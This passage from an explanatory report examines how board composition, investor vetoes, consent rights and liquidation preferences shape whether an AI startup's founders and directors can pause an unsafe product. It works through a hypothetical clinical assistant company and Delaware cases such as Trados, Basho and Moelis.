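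Across generations of startups, however, investor control has fallen, as the Series A figures showed. After the second round, investors controlled 60% of boards at companies first financed in 2003, but about 25% at those first financed in 2013. Ewens and Malenko attribute much of this to changes in bargaining power. They tested this using the arrival of Amazon's cloud computing service in 2006, which meant many internet startups no longer had to buy their own servers. Compared with other startups, those that benefited most became 6.7 percentage points more likely to have a founder-controlled board after the first round, and 7.3 points less likely to have an investor-controlled one.

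By the same reasoning, an AI company that needs a lot of computing power would probably have to give up more control, unless investors are competing to fund it. The data stop in 2017, before the AI boom, and overrepresent companies that later went public. They also leave out informal influence, since they only count board seats.

### AI founders who cannot be outvoted

Competition to invest in the most sought-after AI companies has been strong enough to reverse the usual pattern. In May 2025, *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) described a report by The Information about Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was leading a $2 billion round at a $10 billion valuation. Under the reported terms, Murati would have as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one.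 On a board with four other directors, she would have five of the nine votes. The founding team's shares would also carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. The company declined to comment.

When directors have unequal votes, Delaware's statute counts votes instead of people, so under the default rules a founder with five votes out of nine could form a quorum alone.

Greg Sands, an investor with 25 years' experience, told Garfinkle that he had first seen a weighted vote of this kind in another deal shortly before. He saw it as a way to stop investor directors from gradually outnumbering everyone else. Nnamdi Okike, another investor, expected it to remain rare because it defeats the purpose of having a board. The arrangement may also be temporary, since investors in later rounds can demand more conventional terms if the company's performance disappoints.

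By May 2026, the law firm Goodwin was seeing more founders ask for several such protections at once, and in earlier funding rounds. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* lists founder majorities on the board, founder seats with extra votes, and common stock with ten votes a share. Some founders also get a veto over hiring and firing executives. They exercise it as stockholders, so they owe the company fewer duties when they use it. Goodwin stresses that these terms appear only in a narrow part of the market and that standard terms are still the norm elsewhere. The example company has eight months of cash and has yet to earn a milestone payment, so its founders would be unlikely to get them.

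A founder who cannot be dismissed can pause a product for as long as the money lasts. Founders may also understand the danger better than anyone else on the board. Weiss argues that outside directors committed to safety may make worse decisions than insiders because they know less about the technology. If the example company's chief executive had Murati's reported voting power, he could keep the assistant off for the three months needed to fix a dosing error without first persuading the other directors.

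But the same votes would protect him if he ignored the error. The other directors could question him and record their objections, but they could not dismiss him the way OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Epstein's *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* summarizes research which found that founder-friendly governance can increase the risk of fraud inside startups. This is only indirect evidence about unsafe products, but a founder who can hide poor sales from a weak board can probably hide poor test results too.

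Weiss's argument about knowledge also has a limit here. Goodwin describes special board rights that do not require the founder to keep working at the company. A founder who left two years ago could therefore overrule the people who now run the safety tests.

Founder control is a good safeguard only if the founder is careful, and investors and staff have to judge that years before the difficult decision. The example company would do better to protect the decision to pause than to make one person impossible to remove. Protecting the pause may also be easier for its founders to negotiate, because it takes less power from the investors.

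### Terms worth negotiating

On an evenly divided board, the founders should focus first on the independent director's seat. They should insist that both sides approve the candidate, and look for someone who understands clinical software well enough to question the managers. The agreement should also include a procedure for when the two sides cannot agree within, for example, 60 days, such as asking a medical body to choose from a short list. Some companies go further and let outsiders elect directors, as Anthropic does through a trust.

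The founders should then replace the template's rule that three of the other four directors can remove the independent director, because it lets the investor directors do so by winning over just one founder. A promise to remove the independent director only for cause would make that director freer to support an unpopular pause, provided the definition of cause excludes votes cast in good faith. The promise belongs in the voting agreement because the Court of Chancery held in the *VAALCO* case (2015) that a company whose whole board stands for election each year cannot impose such a rule through its charter or bylaws. A fixed term of two or three years would keep the clause from protecting a negligent director indefinitely.

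A board can normally dismiss an officer at any time, so the chief executive needs a different kind of protection. An employment contract can say that ordering a pause in good faith is not cause for dismissal. The directors could still dismiss the chief executive, who would then keep the severance pay and stock promised for dismissal without cause.

Finally, the board's written resolution on who may order a pause needs precise terms. At the example company, it might authorize the head of safety to suspend the assistant for up to 14 days on credible evidence that it could injure a patient. The head of safety would have to notify every director within 24 hours, and the chief executive would need the board's approval to dismiss the head of safety during the pause. The company spends about $560,000 in 14 days, less than 6% of its cash, so the directors would have time to investigate without risking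 the company's survival.

The wording should specify what happens on the fifteenth day. A three-three board split restarts the assistant if the pause expires unless the board extends it, but keeps the assistant off if the pause continues until the board ends it. Investors will probably accept automatic expiry more readily, though even that guarantees a two-week pause only if the resolution stays in force.

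An ordinary board majority can repeal a resolution at any meeting, including one called on the first day of a pause. Putting the officer's authority in the charter would make it much harder to remove, because the stockholders would also have to approve the change.

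## Which decisions need investors' consent

Amending the charter to give an officer the power to pause would require approval from the board and a majority of all stockholders. At most venture-backed companies, the preferred stockholders would also have to consent separately, because the protective provisions let them veto charter amendments.

The September 2023 edition of NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* lists ten kinds of action that need investors' consent, several of them in brackets for the parties to keep or strike out. The list doesn't mention pausing a product, refusing a customer or publishing a vulnerability, so it matters mainly if the company needs to raise money or reorganize after such a decision.

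Consent must come from the "Requisite Holders", the investors who together hold whatever share of the preferred stock the charter specifies. *Founders' Cheatsheet* (Mancero, 2021) puts the usual threshold at more than 50%, but warns that a lead investor with less than half sometimes insists that its own vote be required. Suppose one fund paid $26 million of the example company's $40 million and the other paid $14 million, at the same price per share. The larger fund holds 65% of the preferred stock. If the threshold is a majority, that fund alone can grant or refuse consent. If it is 70%, the company needs consent from both funds, so the smaller one can block a rescue that the larger one supports.

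Mancero says the lists of decisions that need investors' consent tend to be shorter in early rounds, and that later investors sometimes get separate vetoes for their own series. Nixon Peabody finds that these rights become more complex as the number of stockholders increases.

### The charter list, item by item

| The company needs consent to | What investors could block |
|---|---|
| Close down, merge, or sell or exclusively license nearly all its assets | Shutting the company instead of relaunching, or handing the product to a nonprofit |
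| Change the charter or bylaws | A permanent power to pause, or a switch to public benefit status |
| Issue stock ranking equal to or above the existing preferred stock | A new investor's money, on the terms that investor would normally expect |
| Change the number of authorized shares | A large sale of common stock |
| Issue digital tokens | Nothing likely to matter here |
| Buy back stock or pay dividends | Buying out an investor who opposes the pause |
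| Create or enlarge an employee stock plan | New grants to keep staff during a long pause |
| Borrow above an agreed sum, or pledge assets | A loan to cover the cost of the pause |
| Own part of a subsidiary | A joint venture with a hospital group to repair the product |
| Change the number of directors or their votes | An extra board seat for a safety expert |

The item on the charter and bylaws has an optional limit that lets investors veto only changes that harm the special rights of the preferred stock. If the parties keep this limit, founders could argue that a pause power changes how the company operates but does not affect those rights. Without the limit, even a small change to the bylaws needs investors' consent. A board resolution does not need their consent in either case, which is one reason to start with a resolution.

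Borrowing is the item most likely to determine how long a pause can last. If the dosing error takes six months to fix instead of three, the example company will have spent $7.2 million and have $2.8 million left, enough for a little over two months. A bank might offer to lend it $4 million, but if the charter limits borrowing to $1 million without the investors' consent, the company cannot take the loan unless they agree.

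A company may need investors' consent even to sell SAFEs. An optional phrase extends the investors' veto to promises to issue stock, and NVCA confirms in a footnote that this covers SAFEs and convertible notes. The company can sell common stock without investors' consent because it ranks below the preferred, but only up to the number of shares the charter authorizes, which many investors keep low.

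The company may also have to offer new stock to its larger investors first. Under NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), they have 20 days to buy their share, and those who buy all of it get another 10 days to buy what the others declined. A bracketed alternative, much better suited to a company that is running out of cash, lets the company sell first and notify the investors within 30 days afterwards.

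Companies can get some funding without investors' consent. The model clause offers an exception for ordinary supplier credit, and a clinic chain that pays a year's fees in advance is normally buying a service, not making a loan. Founders who expect difficult safety decisions could arrange such contracts before they need the money.

A loan that directors take without the required consent may still stand unless the charter says that unapproved acts are void. In *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical* (2010), a company had issued promissory notes in breach of a preferred stockholder's consent right. The Court of Chancery refused to cancel them, because doing so might have made the company insolvent and money could compensate the investor. NVCA's drafters responded with optional wording that makes any unapproved act void from the start. They cite later cases in which Delaware courts enforced similar wording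 without weighing the hardship it caused. A bank's lawyers can read the charter, so a company with that wording would have trouble finding a lender willing to proceed without the investors' consent.

### The investor directors' list

Some companies also promise not to take certain steps without an investor director's vote. These steps are closer to daily management than those on the charter list. They are listed in the second half of NVCA's model term sheet, and the wording has changed considerably since 2020.

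| Subject | Term sheet, August 2020 | Investors' rights agreement, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Hiring, firing, pay and option grants | The same, plus stock awards |
| Lines of business | Changing the main business, entering a new line or leaving the current one | No longer listed; material changes to the approved annual budget need a vote instead |
| Technology | Selling, licensing or pledging material technology, except through ordinary licenses | Much the same, with an added exception for ordinary product sales |
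| Large deals | Strategic relationships in which the company gives or receives assets above an agreed value | Only those in which the company gives more than a suggested $1 million |

By October 2025, NVCA had removed the whole list from the covenants in the investors' rights agreement. An optional clause about subsidiaries still refers to groups of directors whose approval the company needs, which suggests that the drafters expect such rights to exist elsewhere. The charter is the most likely place to find them. JD Supra's *Summary of Significant Change* describes an earlier revision under which any requirement for a specific director's approval must appear in the charter, following the Court of Chancery's decision in *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* (2015). The wording of both documents may since have changed, because NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* includes them in its latest revision.

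The number of investor directors who must approve a decision also matters. NVCA's 2020 term sheet lets the parties require approval from "at least one" investor director or from "each of" them. In the example company, either investor director could block a decision alone under the second option. But these directors, unlike a fund voting its stock, owe duties to the company. NVCA (2024) says in a footnote to the investors' rights agreement that board approval is easier to obtain in practice than stockholder approval.

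Under the item on executives, a contract that promises the chief executive severance after a good-faith pause would need an investor director's vote, because it changes an executive's pay. Hiring or dismissing the head of safety would also need that vote if the head of safety is an executive officer. The 2025 agreement separately offers a covenant requiring the board to approve any severance arrangement that could pay one person more than $200,000.

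Publishing a written account of a vulnerability should not need approval under this list, because it does not license any technology. Releasing the assistant's code so that outsiders can check the repair might need approval, and so might giving a testing laboratory a copy of the model, because neither is obviously an ordinary license for a company that normally sells subscriptions.

No version requires the company to get approval before refusing a customer. But the 2020 wording on large deals could cover a partnership in which a hospital chain contributes valuable assets to the company. An investor director who distrusted the chain's plans could then vote against the deal. The 2024 wording gives the director that veto only if the company itself contributes enough to reach the threshold.

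The 2025 agreement has optional limits on foreign investors' involvement in substantive decisions about releasing critical technology or handling Americans' sensitive personal data. The limits, which don't stop investors from voting their shares, are meant to avoid a national-security review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. A clinical AI company may well hold such data, so it should take advice before giving a foreign fund a contractual say over product releases.

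### When a pause might count as leaving a business

Companies that closed their rounds on the older wording may still need an investor director's approval to leave their current line of business. The 2020 term sheet does not define what counts as leaving. In ordinary English, a company that stops selling its product for three months while its engineers repair it has not left the business, even if it sells nothing else.

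The argument becomes harder to make as the pause continues and the company gives up the means to resume sales. If the example company cancelled its clinic contracts, moved its engineers to an unrelated product and set no conditions for a relaunch, an investor could reasonably say that it had left the business. Directors can strengthen their position by recording the fault, the repair plan, the tests that would permit a relaunch, and the date of the next review. They should also keep the staff and licenses needed for a relaunch.

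NVCA adopted the budget test to remove ambiguity and make the clause easier to administer. The test may cover a much shorter pause. If the example company, which spends $14.4 million a year, moves $900,000 from marketing to outside testing, it changes about 6% of its budget. The model does not define "material", so it is unclear whether that transfer needs an investor director's vote. A footnote suggests using a dollar amount instead. A $1 million threshold would allow the transfer without a vote.

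It is less clear whether losing revenue requires consent. A budget forecasts income as well as spending, but missing a forecast is different from approving a new one. A short pause could therefore go ahead without a vote if the directors don't revise the budget. They would probably need an investor director's approval to adopt a revised budget that assumes six months without sales.

### Longer lists in Britain and Germany

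American charters usually require investors' consent for a fairly short list of decisions. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) lists mergers and asset sales, winding up, new stock of equal or higher rank, harmful charter changes, and dividends. Morrison Foerster's *2025 Global VC Terms Report* (2025) notes that practice abroad follows the NVCA model in some cases but not others.

British consent lists often extend further into management. They commonly cover the annual business plan, major changes to the business, contracts above a set value, senior appointments and significant lawsuits. A pause that departs from the approved plan might need consent, and so might settling an injured patient's claim. If the list covers ending major contracts, dropping an existing customer could also need consent, but declining a new one normally would not.

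Such lists are also harder for outsiders to find. The British trade body's model Series A documents include a shareholders' agreement and articles of association, according to Northridge Law's *Early-stage investments*. Companies file their articles publicly, but the consent list is generally in the shareholders' agreement, which they usually keep private.

Shareholders in some European companies can also give orders. Under Britain's default articles for private companies, holders of 75% of the votes cast can direct the board to take a specific action. The example company's investors, with 40%, could not pass such a resolution alone, but they could block one, or block a change to the articles. In a German GmbH, the usual form for a startup there, shareholders can generally instruct the managing directors by a simple majority. With allies holding a little over 10%, the same investors could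 order a relaunch unless the company's articles or shareholders' agreement prevented it.

### How Delaware courts read a veto

Delaware judges read the special rights of preferred stock strictly, and investors have failed to enforce loosely worded vetoes. In *Benchmark v. Vague* (2002), the venture firm Benchmark, which held preferred stock in Juniper Financial, tried to stop Juniper from selling higher-ranking stock to the Canadian bank CIBC. Benchmark had a veto over changes that harmed its shares, but Juniper made the changes through a merger with its own subsidiary. The Court of Chancery refused to stop the deal because the veto did not clearly extend to mergers.

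NVCA's model now covers acts carried out "directly or indirectly", including by merger, and lists mergers as a separate item. The drafters left out a general ban on evading investors' rights because they thought it would encourage lawsuits from dissatisfied minority investors and add little if the specific vetoes were well written.

*Greenmont v. Mary's Gone Crackers* (2012) involved a different way around a veto. Greenmont held Series B preferred stock in a snack maker, and changes to that series' rights needed its holders' consent. But the charter also let a majority of all the preferred stock convert every preferred share into common stock. The majority did so, and Greenmont lost its veto along with its preferred shares. The Court of Chancery held that the conversion did not need Series B consent, because it used a power already in the charter and did not change anyone's rights.

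Courts' strict reading of veto clauses helps a company that pauses, because a judge is unlikely to find a veto over product safety in a clause about debt. But it also makes a veto a risky way to protect safety. If a seed fund's own series of preferred stock carried a veto over repealing the pause policy, larger investors might remove that veto by merger or conversion unless its wording covered both.

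### When withholding consent goes too far

An investor can usually refuse consent for selfish reasons. *Basho Technologies v. Georgetown Basho Investors* (2018) shows when a court may hold the investor responsible for the result.

Basho, a database software company, needed repeated rounds of venture funding. Georgetown, an investment vehicle controlled by Chester Davenport, had obtained vetoes over new financing. It used them to cut Basho off from other sources of capital and interfered when managers tried to find an alternative. By early 2014, Basho was nearly out of cash and accepted a Series G investment on Georgetown's terms. The deal gave Georgetown control and badly diluted earlier investors, and the company later collapsed.

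The Court of Chancery found that Georgetown had effectively controlled Basho in the Series G deal, though it did not yet hold a majority of the votes. Georgetown therefore owed fiduciary duties to the company and its other stockholders, and had to prove that the deal was fair. It failed to do so, and the court awarded about $20.3 million in damages. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2019.

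The court treated Georgetown as a controller because it had combined its veto with other pressure to leave Basho with only one option, not because of the veto alone. If the example company's larger fund only declined to approve the $4 million bank loan, it would probably be within its rights. It would face much more legal risk if it also drove away other investors, waited for the cash to run out, and then offered its own money in return for board control and an immediate relaunch.

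Directors should keep records of every financing offer and every refusal, because a later claim would depend on them. But even a strong claim would not keep a pause going. The *Basho* judgment came more than four years after the financing, when no business was left to save.

### Vetoes in private contracts

The vetoes in *Benchmark* and *Greenmont* were in charters. In February 2024, *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* cast doubt on vetoes that companies grant by contract. The investment bank Moelis had agreed to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking many important steps. These included share issues, larger debts, some appointments and removals of officers, annual budgets and material contracts, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Changes to Stockholder Consent Rights after Moelis Decision*.

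The Court of Chancery held that the agreement took away too much of the board's power under section 141(a). According to Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024), the ruling meant that such restrictions had to be in the charter. Ordinary protective provisions were already there, but many promises in investors' rights agreements were not.

After the Moelis ruling, NVCA quickly added a clause to its model documents that makes some of a company's promises to investors subject to its directors' fiduciary duties. *NVCA Updates Model Legal Documents to Address Moelis Ruling* lists cybersecurity among the subjects affected. A company that used the updated documents may have promised its investors certain security measures, but only as far as its directors' duties allow.

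Delaware's legislature then added section 122(18) to the corporation statute, effective August 1, 2024. The section lets a company give current or prospective stockholders contractual vetoes in return for something of value, as long as the terms would be lawful in a charter and do not conflict with the company's own charter. Morgan Lewis stresses that directors still owe fiduciary duties when they sign or carry out such a contract. The October 2025 edition of the investors' rights agreement no longer includes the general fiduciary duty clause among its covenants.

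In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* judgment because the stockholder had sued too late over a 2014 agreement. The court held that any defect made the agreement's terms voidable, not void, so the delay barred the claim. It did not decide whether the terms would have survived a prompt challenge under the old law. Section 122(18) matters more for newer agreements.

Founders can therefore put a safety veto in a contract with a stockholder, and the statute allows that contract to require a third party's approval. A charter veto is easier for outsiders to verify and can make an unauthorized act void. A contract is easier to keep confidential and usually easier to amend, but someone who breaks it may only have to pay damages.

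### Wording to ask for

Mancero gives founders another reason to settle the vetoes at the term sheet stage: investors who write only "customary protective provisions" often demand the full list later. The example company's founders could start with an exception like this:

> The company may suspend a product for up to 180 days without investors' consent if the board, or an officer it has authorized, believes in good faith that the product could injure people. A suspension does not count as exiting a line of business or changing the budget.

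This exception should apply to both the charter list and the investor directors' list. It should also let the company refuse a customer or publish a vulnerability without any investor's consent, though the company must still keep its other confidentiality promises.

The right to pause will be worth little if the company cannot pay its bills during the pause. Mancero describes three common ways to narrow an investor veto: accept the board's approval instead, apply the veto only to acts that harm the preferred stock, or set a dollar threshold. A dollar threshold is the easiest to use for debt. If the example company could borrow $4 million without investors' consent during a safety pause, the loan would cover a little over three months of its costs. Investors could fairly object that the lender would be repaid before them if the company failed. The founders could offer to limit the loan to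 operating costs and require approval from directors with no personal stake in it.

For larger loans, the founders should ask for a time limit on consent. The company spends about $40,000 a day, so it would spend $1.2 million while waiting 30 days for a fund to answer. The charter could treat silence as consent five business days after the investors receive the full terms. This would work for a veto that the parties created themselves, but it could not replace a stockholder vote that Delaware law requires, such as the vote on a merger.

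Founders can also ask for a veto held by the common stockholders. It works best for lasting changes, such as repealing the pause policy or giving up public benefit status, because a vote of employees and former employees would be too slow for an emergency. The common stockholders could block those changes even if investors controlled the board, but they could not order a pause.

The clause should count only common stock that did not come from converted preferred shares. Otherwise the investors could convert their shares into 40% of the common stock and would need only a little over 10% more to defeat the veto. The clause should also cover mergers and conversions to another legal form, for the reason Benchmark discovered. If the founders hold most of the common stock, they control the veto, so staff who want a separate check should ask for a majority of the shares held by current employees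 other than the founders. Employees who have not exercised their options would have no vote.

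## How liquidation preferences change who gains from a pause

Stockholders with a vote or a veto will usually consider what each outcome would pay them. At a company with preferred stock, a sale can repay the investors in full and leave founders and employees with nothing. Investors may therefore disagree with founders and employees about a pause, even if they all agree on the danger and the chances of fixing it.

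### How each kind of preference pays

Pausing a product does not trigger payment of a liquidation preference, which is due when a company winds up or is sold. Under NVCA's 2020 term sheet, most mergers and an exclusive license of nearly all the company's assets also trigger the payment, unless an agreed share of the preferred stockholders decide otherwise.

The term sheet offers three versions of the liquidation preference. Investors with non-participating preferred stock take the preference or convert to common stock, whichever pays more. Investors with participating preferred stock get the preference and then a share of what is left. Capped participating stock works the same way until the investors' total reaches an agreed limit, although they can still convert if that would pay more. The preference is a multiple of what the investors paid, so a 2x preference returns twice their investment.

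In the formulas below, P is the money left for stockholders after debts and costs, I is the sum invested, m is the multiple, s is the investors' share if they convert, and c is the cap as a multiple of I. "Min" means the smaller of two amounts and "max" the larger. Common stockholders receive the rest.

| Type | Investors receive |
|---|---|
| Non-participating | max(min(P, mI), sP) |
| Participating | min(P, mI) + s × max(P − mI, 0) |
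| Capped participating | max(min(participating amount, cI), sP) |

At the example company, I is $40 million and s is 40%. Each cell in the next table shows the investors' payout followed by the common stockholders' payout, in millions of dollars.

| Preference | Sale for $50 million | Sale for $150 million | Sale for $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x non-participating | 40 / 10 | 60 / 90 | 120 / 180 |
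| 2x non-participating | 50 / 0 | 80 / 70 | 120 / 180 |
| 1x participating | 44 / 6 | 84 / 66 | 144 / 156 |
| 1x participating, capped at 2x | 44 / 6 | 80 / 70 | 120 / 180 |

With a 1x non-participating preference, the investors convert only if the price exceeds $100 million. At any price between $40 million and $100 million, they receive $40 million. Even if a three-month repair were certain to raise the price from $50 million to $90 million, the investors would gain nothing and the common stockholders would gain the full $40 million. With uncapped participating stock, the investors would get $16 million of that increase. Participation costs founders money, but it can give investors a better reason to wait for a repair.

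Weiss calls the 1x non-participating preference a prominent market standard, citing first-quarter 2024 data from Carta, which keeps share records for startups. Weiss gives no percentages for any type of preference, but a founder offered a 2x or participating preference can reasonably ask why the terms differ from that standard.

A company with several series of preferred stock also needs a rule about which investors collect first. Suppose a new fund pays $20 million for stock with a 1x preference to keep the example company running through a long pause, and the company later sells for $50 million. If the new stock ranks first, the new fund gets $20 million and the earlier investors get $30 million. If all the preferred stock ranks equally, the new fund gets about $16.7 million and the earlier investors about $33.3 million. Founders and employees get nothing either way, because the preferences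 now total $60 million, which is more than the sale price.

A cumulative dividend can also enlarge the preference. This optional term adds a fixed percentage each year until the company pays the dividend. At 8%, the example company's preference would grow by $3.2 million a year, or $800,000 during a three-month pause. Founders could ask investors to stop the dividend from accruing during a safety pause.

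The other is a discount on a SAFE. An investor whose SAFE converts at half the new price gets twice as many shares for the same money. If each share carried the full preference, the investor would get a $1 million preference for $500,000. NVCA notes that a company can avoid this by issuing those investors a separate sub-series with a smaller preference.

### When investors gain by selling too early

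Suppose the example company's dosing error proves hard to fix, and a buyer offers $50 million for the company. The directors could instead keep the assistant off the market while engineers rebuild it. They estimate a 25% chance that the company will then be worth $300 million and a 75% chance that it will be worth $10 million. The investors have a 1x non-participating preference.

| Choice | Average value, $ million | To investors | To common stockholders |
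|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Pause and rebuild | 82.5 | 37.5 | 45 |

The pause is worth $32.5 million more in total, but the investors would lose $2.5 million on average by agreeing to it. If the repair fails, their payout drops from $40 million to $10 million, while the common stockholders lose only $10 million. If it succeeds, most of the gain goes to the common stockholders.

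At these prices, the pause is worth more than the sale if the repair has at least a 14% chance of success, but the investors do better with the pause only if the chance exceeds about 27%. Between those figures, they have a financial reason to choose the sale even though the pause is worth more. If they held common stock instead, they would receive $20 million from the sale and an average of $33 million from the pause, so they would favor the pause.

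A 2x liquidation preference makes the conflict worse because the investors would receive all $50 million from the sale, but still only $37.5 million on average from the pause. They would need at least a 36% chance of success to prefer the pause. With a 1x participating preference, they would be almost indifferent, receiving $44 million from the sale and $43.5 million on average from the pause.

The two sides could resolve this by bargaining. With the 1x non-participating preference, the founders and other common stockholders could promise the investors an extra $10 million if the repair succeeds. That would raise the investors' average payout to $40 million, the same as from the sale, and leave the common stockholders with an average of $42.5 million. But the investors would have to believe the repair has a 25% chance of success, and that estimate comes from people who gain far more from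 a pause than the investors do.

They may also dislike waiting. *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), a Delaware Court of Chancery opinion, cites research suggesting that early-stage funds expect their portfolios to return roughly 30% to 50% a year. If the pause took two years to pay off, a fund that required 30% a year would value its $37.5 million at about $22 million today. Funds also have limited time for each company, so they sometimes sell a profitable one to work on another with better prospects.

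### When founders gain by launching too early

Now suppose the best offer is only $35 million. The investors would take all of it, leaving nothing for the common stockholders. The founders could instead launch version 2 before finishing the safety tests. They see a 10% chance that the launch will make the company worth $200 million, and a 90% chance that injuries and lawsuits will leave it worth $5 million.

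| Choice | Average value, $ million | To investors | To common stockholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Launch hastily | 24.5 | 12.5 | 12 |

The launch destroys $10.5 million of value on average, before counting any harm to patients that the company does not pay for. Founders and employees are still better off financially with the launch, since they have nothing to lose. The investors would rather sell, and their veto over new borrowing could help them block the launch if the founders needed a loan to pay for it.

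Investors can also favor the riskier choice. Weiss notes that venture funds rely on a few huge successes to make up for many failures. If the hasty launch had a 10% chance of making the company worth $1 billion, it would pay the investors $44.5 million on average, and they too would have a financial reason to prefer it to the sale. A liquidation preference gives them a reason to be cautious only when the possible gain is modest compared with what they could safely collect now.

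### A sale that paid common stockholders nothing

The *Trados* case shows how a court handles this conflict. Trados made translation software and had raised money from several venture funds since 2000. By 2004 its sales were growing, but too slowly for the funds. The board dismissed the chief executive, began looking for a buyer, and rejected a $40 million offer from a rival, SDL. The new chief executive, Joseph Campbell, asked the funds for more money, but they all declined.

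Campbell secured a $4 million loan facility, and the company then reported record quarterly revenue of $8.7 million and a record profit of $1.1 million. He also presented a plan for the company to remain independent, and recalled that the board discussed it for fifteen minutes. The board instead authorized him to seek $60 million from a sale to SDL, and the sale closed in July 2005.

By then the preferred stockholders' liquidation preferences, including unpaid dividends, came to $57.9 million. A payment plan for managers and some other employees took the first $7.8 million of the price. The preferred stockholders received the remaining $52.2 million, some of which went into escrow. The common stockholders received nothing, but would have received $2.1 million without the payment plan.

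A holder of about 5% of the common stock sued. Laster found that six of the seven directors had a personal interest in the sale or were not independent of someone who did. The directors therefore had to prove that the deal was fair, and Laster found no evidence from the time that they had tried to treat the common stockholders fairly. The directors still won, because Laster concluded that the common stock had been worthless before the sale and its holders had therefore lost nothing. The expert he found more persuasive valued an independent Trados at $51.9 million, less than the preferences, which were growing by 8% a year.

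The example company's directors could find it harder to defend selling for $50 million because they estimate that a pause would be worth $45 million to the common stockholders, who would receive only $10 million from the sale. A judge might reject that estimate, so the directors should get an independent valuation of the repair plan before they choose.

They also need enough directors without a conflict. Since 2025, section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute has offered protection when most directors have a conflict, if a committee of at least two disinterested directors knows the material facts and approves the deal in good faith and with care. The example company has only one independent director. If both founders accepted special payments for supporting the sale, the company would have to add another independent director before it could use that protection.

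### Paying managers to support a sale

Unless a drag-along right lets them force a sale, investors may need the founders' cooperation and can offer money to get it. At Trados, an investor director proposed the managers' payment plan. The board recorded that managers might otherwise lack a reason to stay and pursue a sale, because the preferences were so high. The plan reduced each manager's payment by whatever they received as a stockholder, so managers had little reason to seek a deal that also paid common stockholders.

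Campbell's share was $2.34 million, nearly ten times what he would have earned in a year running the company independently. Jochen Hummel, a founder and director who held 11.9% of the total votes, complained about the conditions attached to his payment. The company raised his share of the plan from 12% to 14%, or about $1.1 million. Two days later, the finance chief described him as "obviously a lock" to vote for the merger.

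The plan cost the common stockholders all of the $2.1 million they would otherwise have received. It cost the preferred stockholders $5.7 million, about 10% of their preferences.

Laster quotes an example from *Carrots & Sticks*, a 2013 paper by Broughman and Fried, that helps explain why such payments work. A startup with $50 million in preferences has an equal chance of being worth $90 million or nothing within a year. A buyer offers $45 million. The preferred stockholders would get all $45 million from a sale but an average of only $25 million from waiting. The common stockholders would get nothing from the sale and an average of $20 million from waiting.

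If the managers owned half of that common stock, a payment of slightly more than $10 million would make the sale better for them. The investors would still be almost $10 million better off than if they had waited. The remaining common stockholders, including employees who had no say in the bargain, would together lose $10 million on average.

At the example company, such a payment could also prevent a dangerous launch. Suppose the founders own two-thirds of the common stock. Launching version 2 would bring them $8 million on average. If the investors gave them slightly more than that from the $35 million sale, the founders would prefer to sell, and the investors would still keep nearly $27 million.

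Investors would find it harder to buy the founders' support for the $50 million sale. With the 1x non-participating preference, the founders would receive about $6.7 million from the sale but give up an average of $30 million from the pause. They would need another $23.3 million to break even, but the investors would gain only $2.5 million from selling. Payments to founders are therefore most likely to end a pause when the common stock is already worth little.

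A board that wants managers to assess a repair plan honestly should avoid rewarding them only for a sale. It could pay the same bonus if they complete the repair and an outside tester confirms that the product is safe. Safety staff should find out whether their managers have a sale bonus, since it may affect how those managers present test results to the board.

### Redemption rights and the cash for a repair

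Some investors have a redemption right, which lets them make the company buy back their preferred stock after a certain date, even without a sale of the company. In its 2020 term sheet, NVCA suggests a date five years after closing, with the original price paid in three annual installments. NVCA says that such rights are rare and that investors exercise them even more rarely.

At the example company, each installment would be about $13.3 million, more than all its cash. Delaware law restricts payments to stockholders if they would leave a company unable to meet its obligations, so the company probably could not pay in full. NVCA notes that investors may therefore ask for stronger remedies, such as the right to elect a majority of the board or to approve cash spending until the company has paid. Either remedy could let investors end a pause, so anyone checking who controls safety decisions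 should look for both in the redemption clause.

The danger begins before the payment date, because a company may cut other spending to save for the payment. According to Foley's *Preferred Stock Redemption Obligations*, a venture fund invested $150 million in preferred stock of ODN Holding, whose internet business, Oversee.net, had been growing quickly through acquisitions. The fund's manager, Oak Hill, came to control all of that preferred stock and most of the common stock. A common stockholder sued, alleging that the directors had changed the business plan and made a series of deals to raise as much cash as possible to redeem Oak Hill's shares.

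Potter Anderson's *Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding Corp* reports that in 2017 the Court of Chancery allowed the main claims to proceed even though the company had a contractual duty to redeem the stock. Weil's *Frederic Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding Corp* (2020) explains that preferred stockholders do not become creditors when they exercise a redemption right, and that directors may decide the company is better off breaking the contract and paying damages. A board could therefore put a safety repair ahead of a redemption payment if it honestly concluded that doing so would serve the company's long-term value.

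The ODN plaintiff lost after a trial in 2020. According to JD Supra, the court held that Oak Hill, the directors and the officers had not breached their duties by saving cash instead of investing in growth. Common stockholders who think a redemption is taking money needed for a repair may therefore have their case heard without winning a remedy. It would be safer to agree in advance that no redemption payment falls due during a safety pause or for a year afterwards, and that missing a payment does not change who elects the board.

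### Do profit caps make investors more cautious?

OpenAI tried to weaken the profit motive by limiting how much investors and employees could earn. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm controlled by its nonprofit parent. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Later investors reportedly had lower caps, including a rumored limit of 20 times on the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019. Unlike holders of capped participating stock, these investors could not avoid the caps by converting to common stock.

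OpenAI said the caps would encourage investors and employees to balance commercial aims with safety. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that left the nonprofit in control and gave all equity holders ordinary stock whose value grows with the company's success. Weiss thinks this may mean OpenAI had removed or changed the caps.

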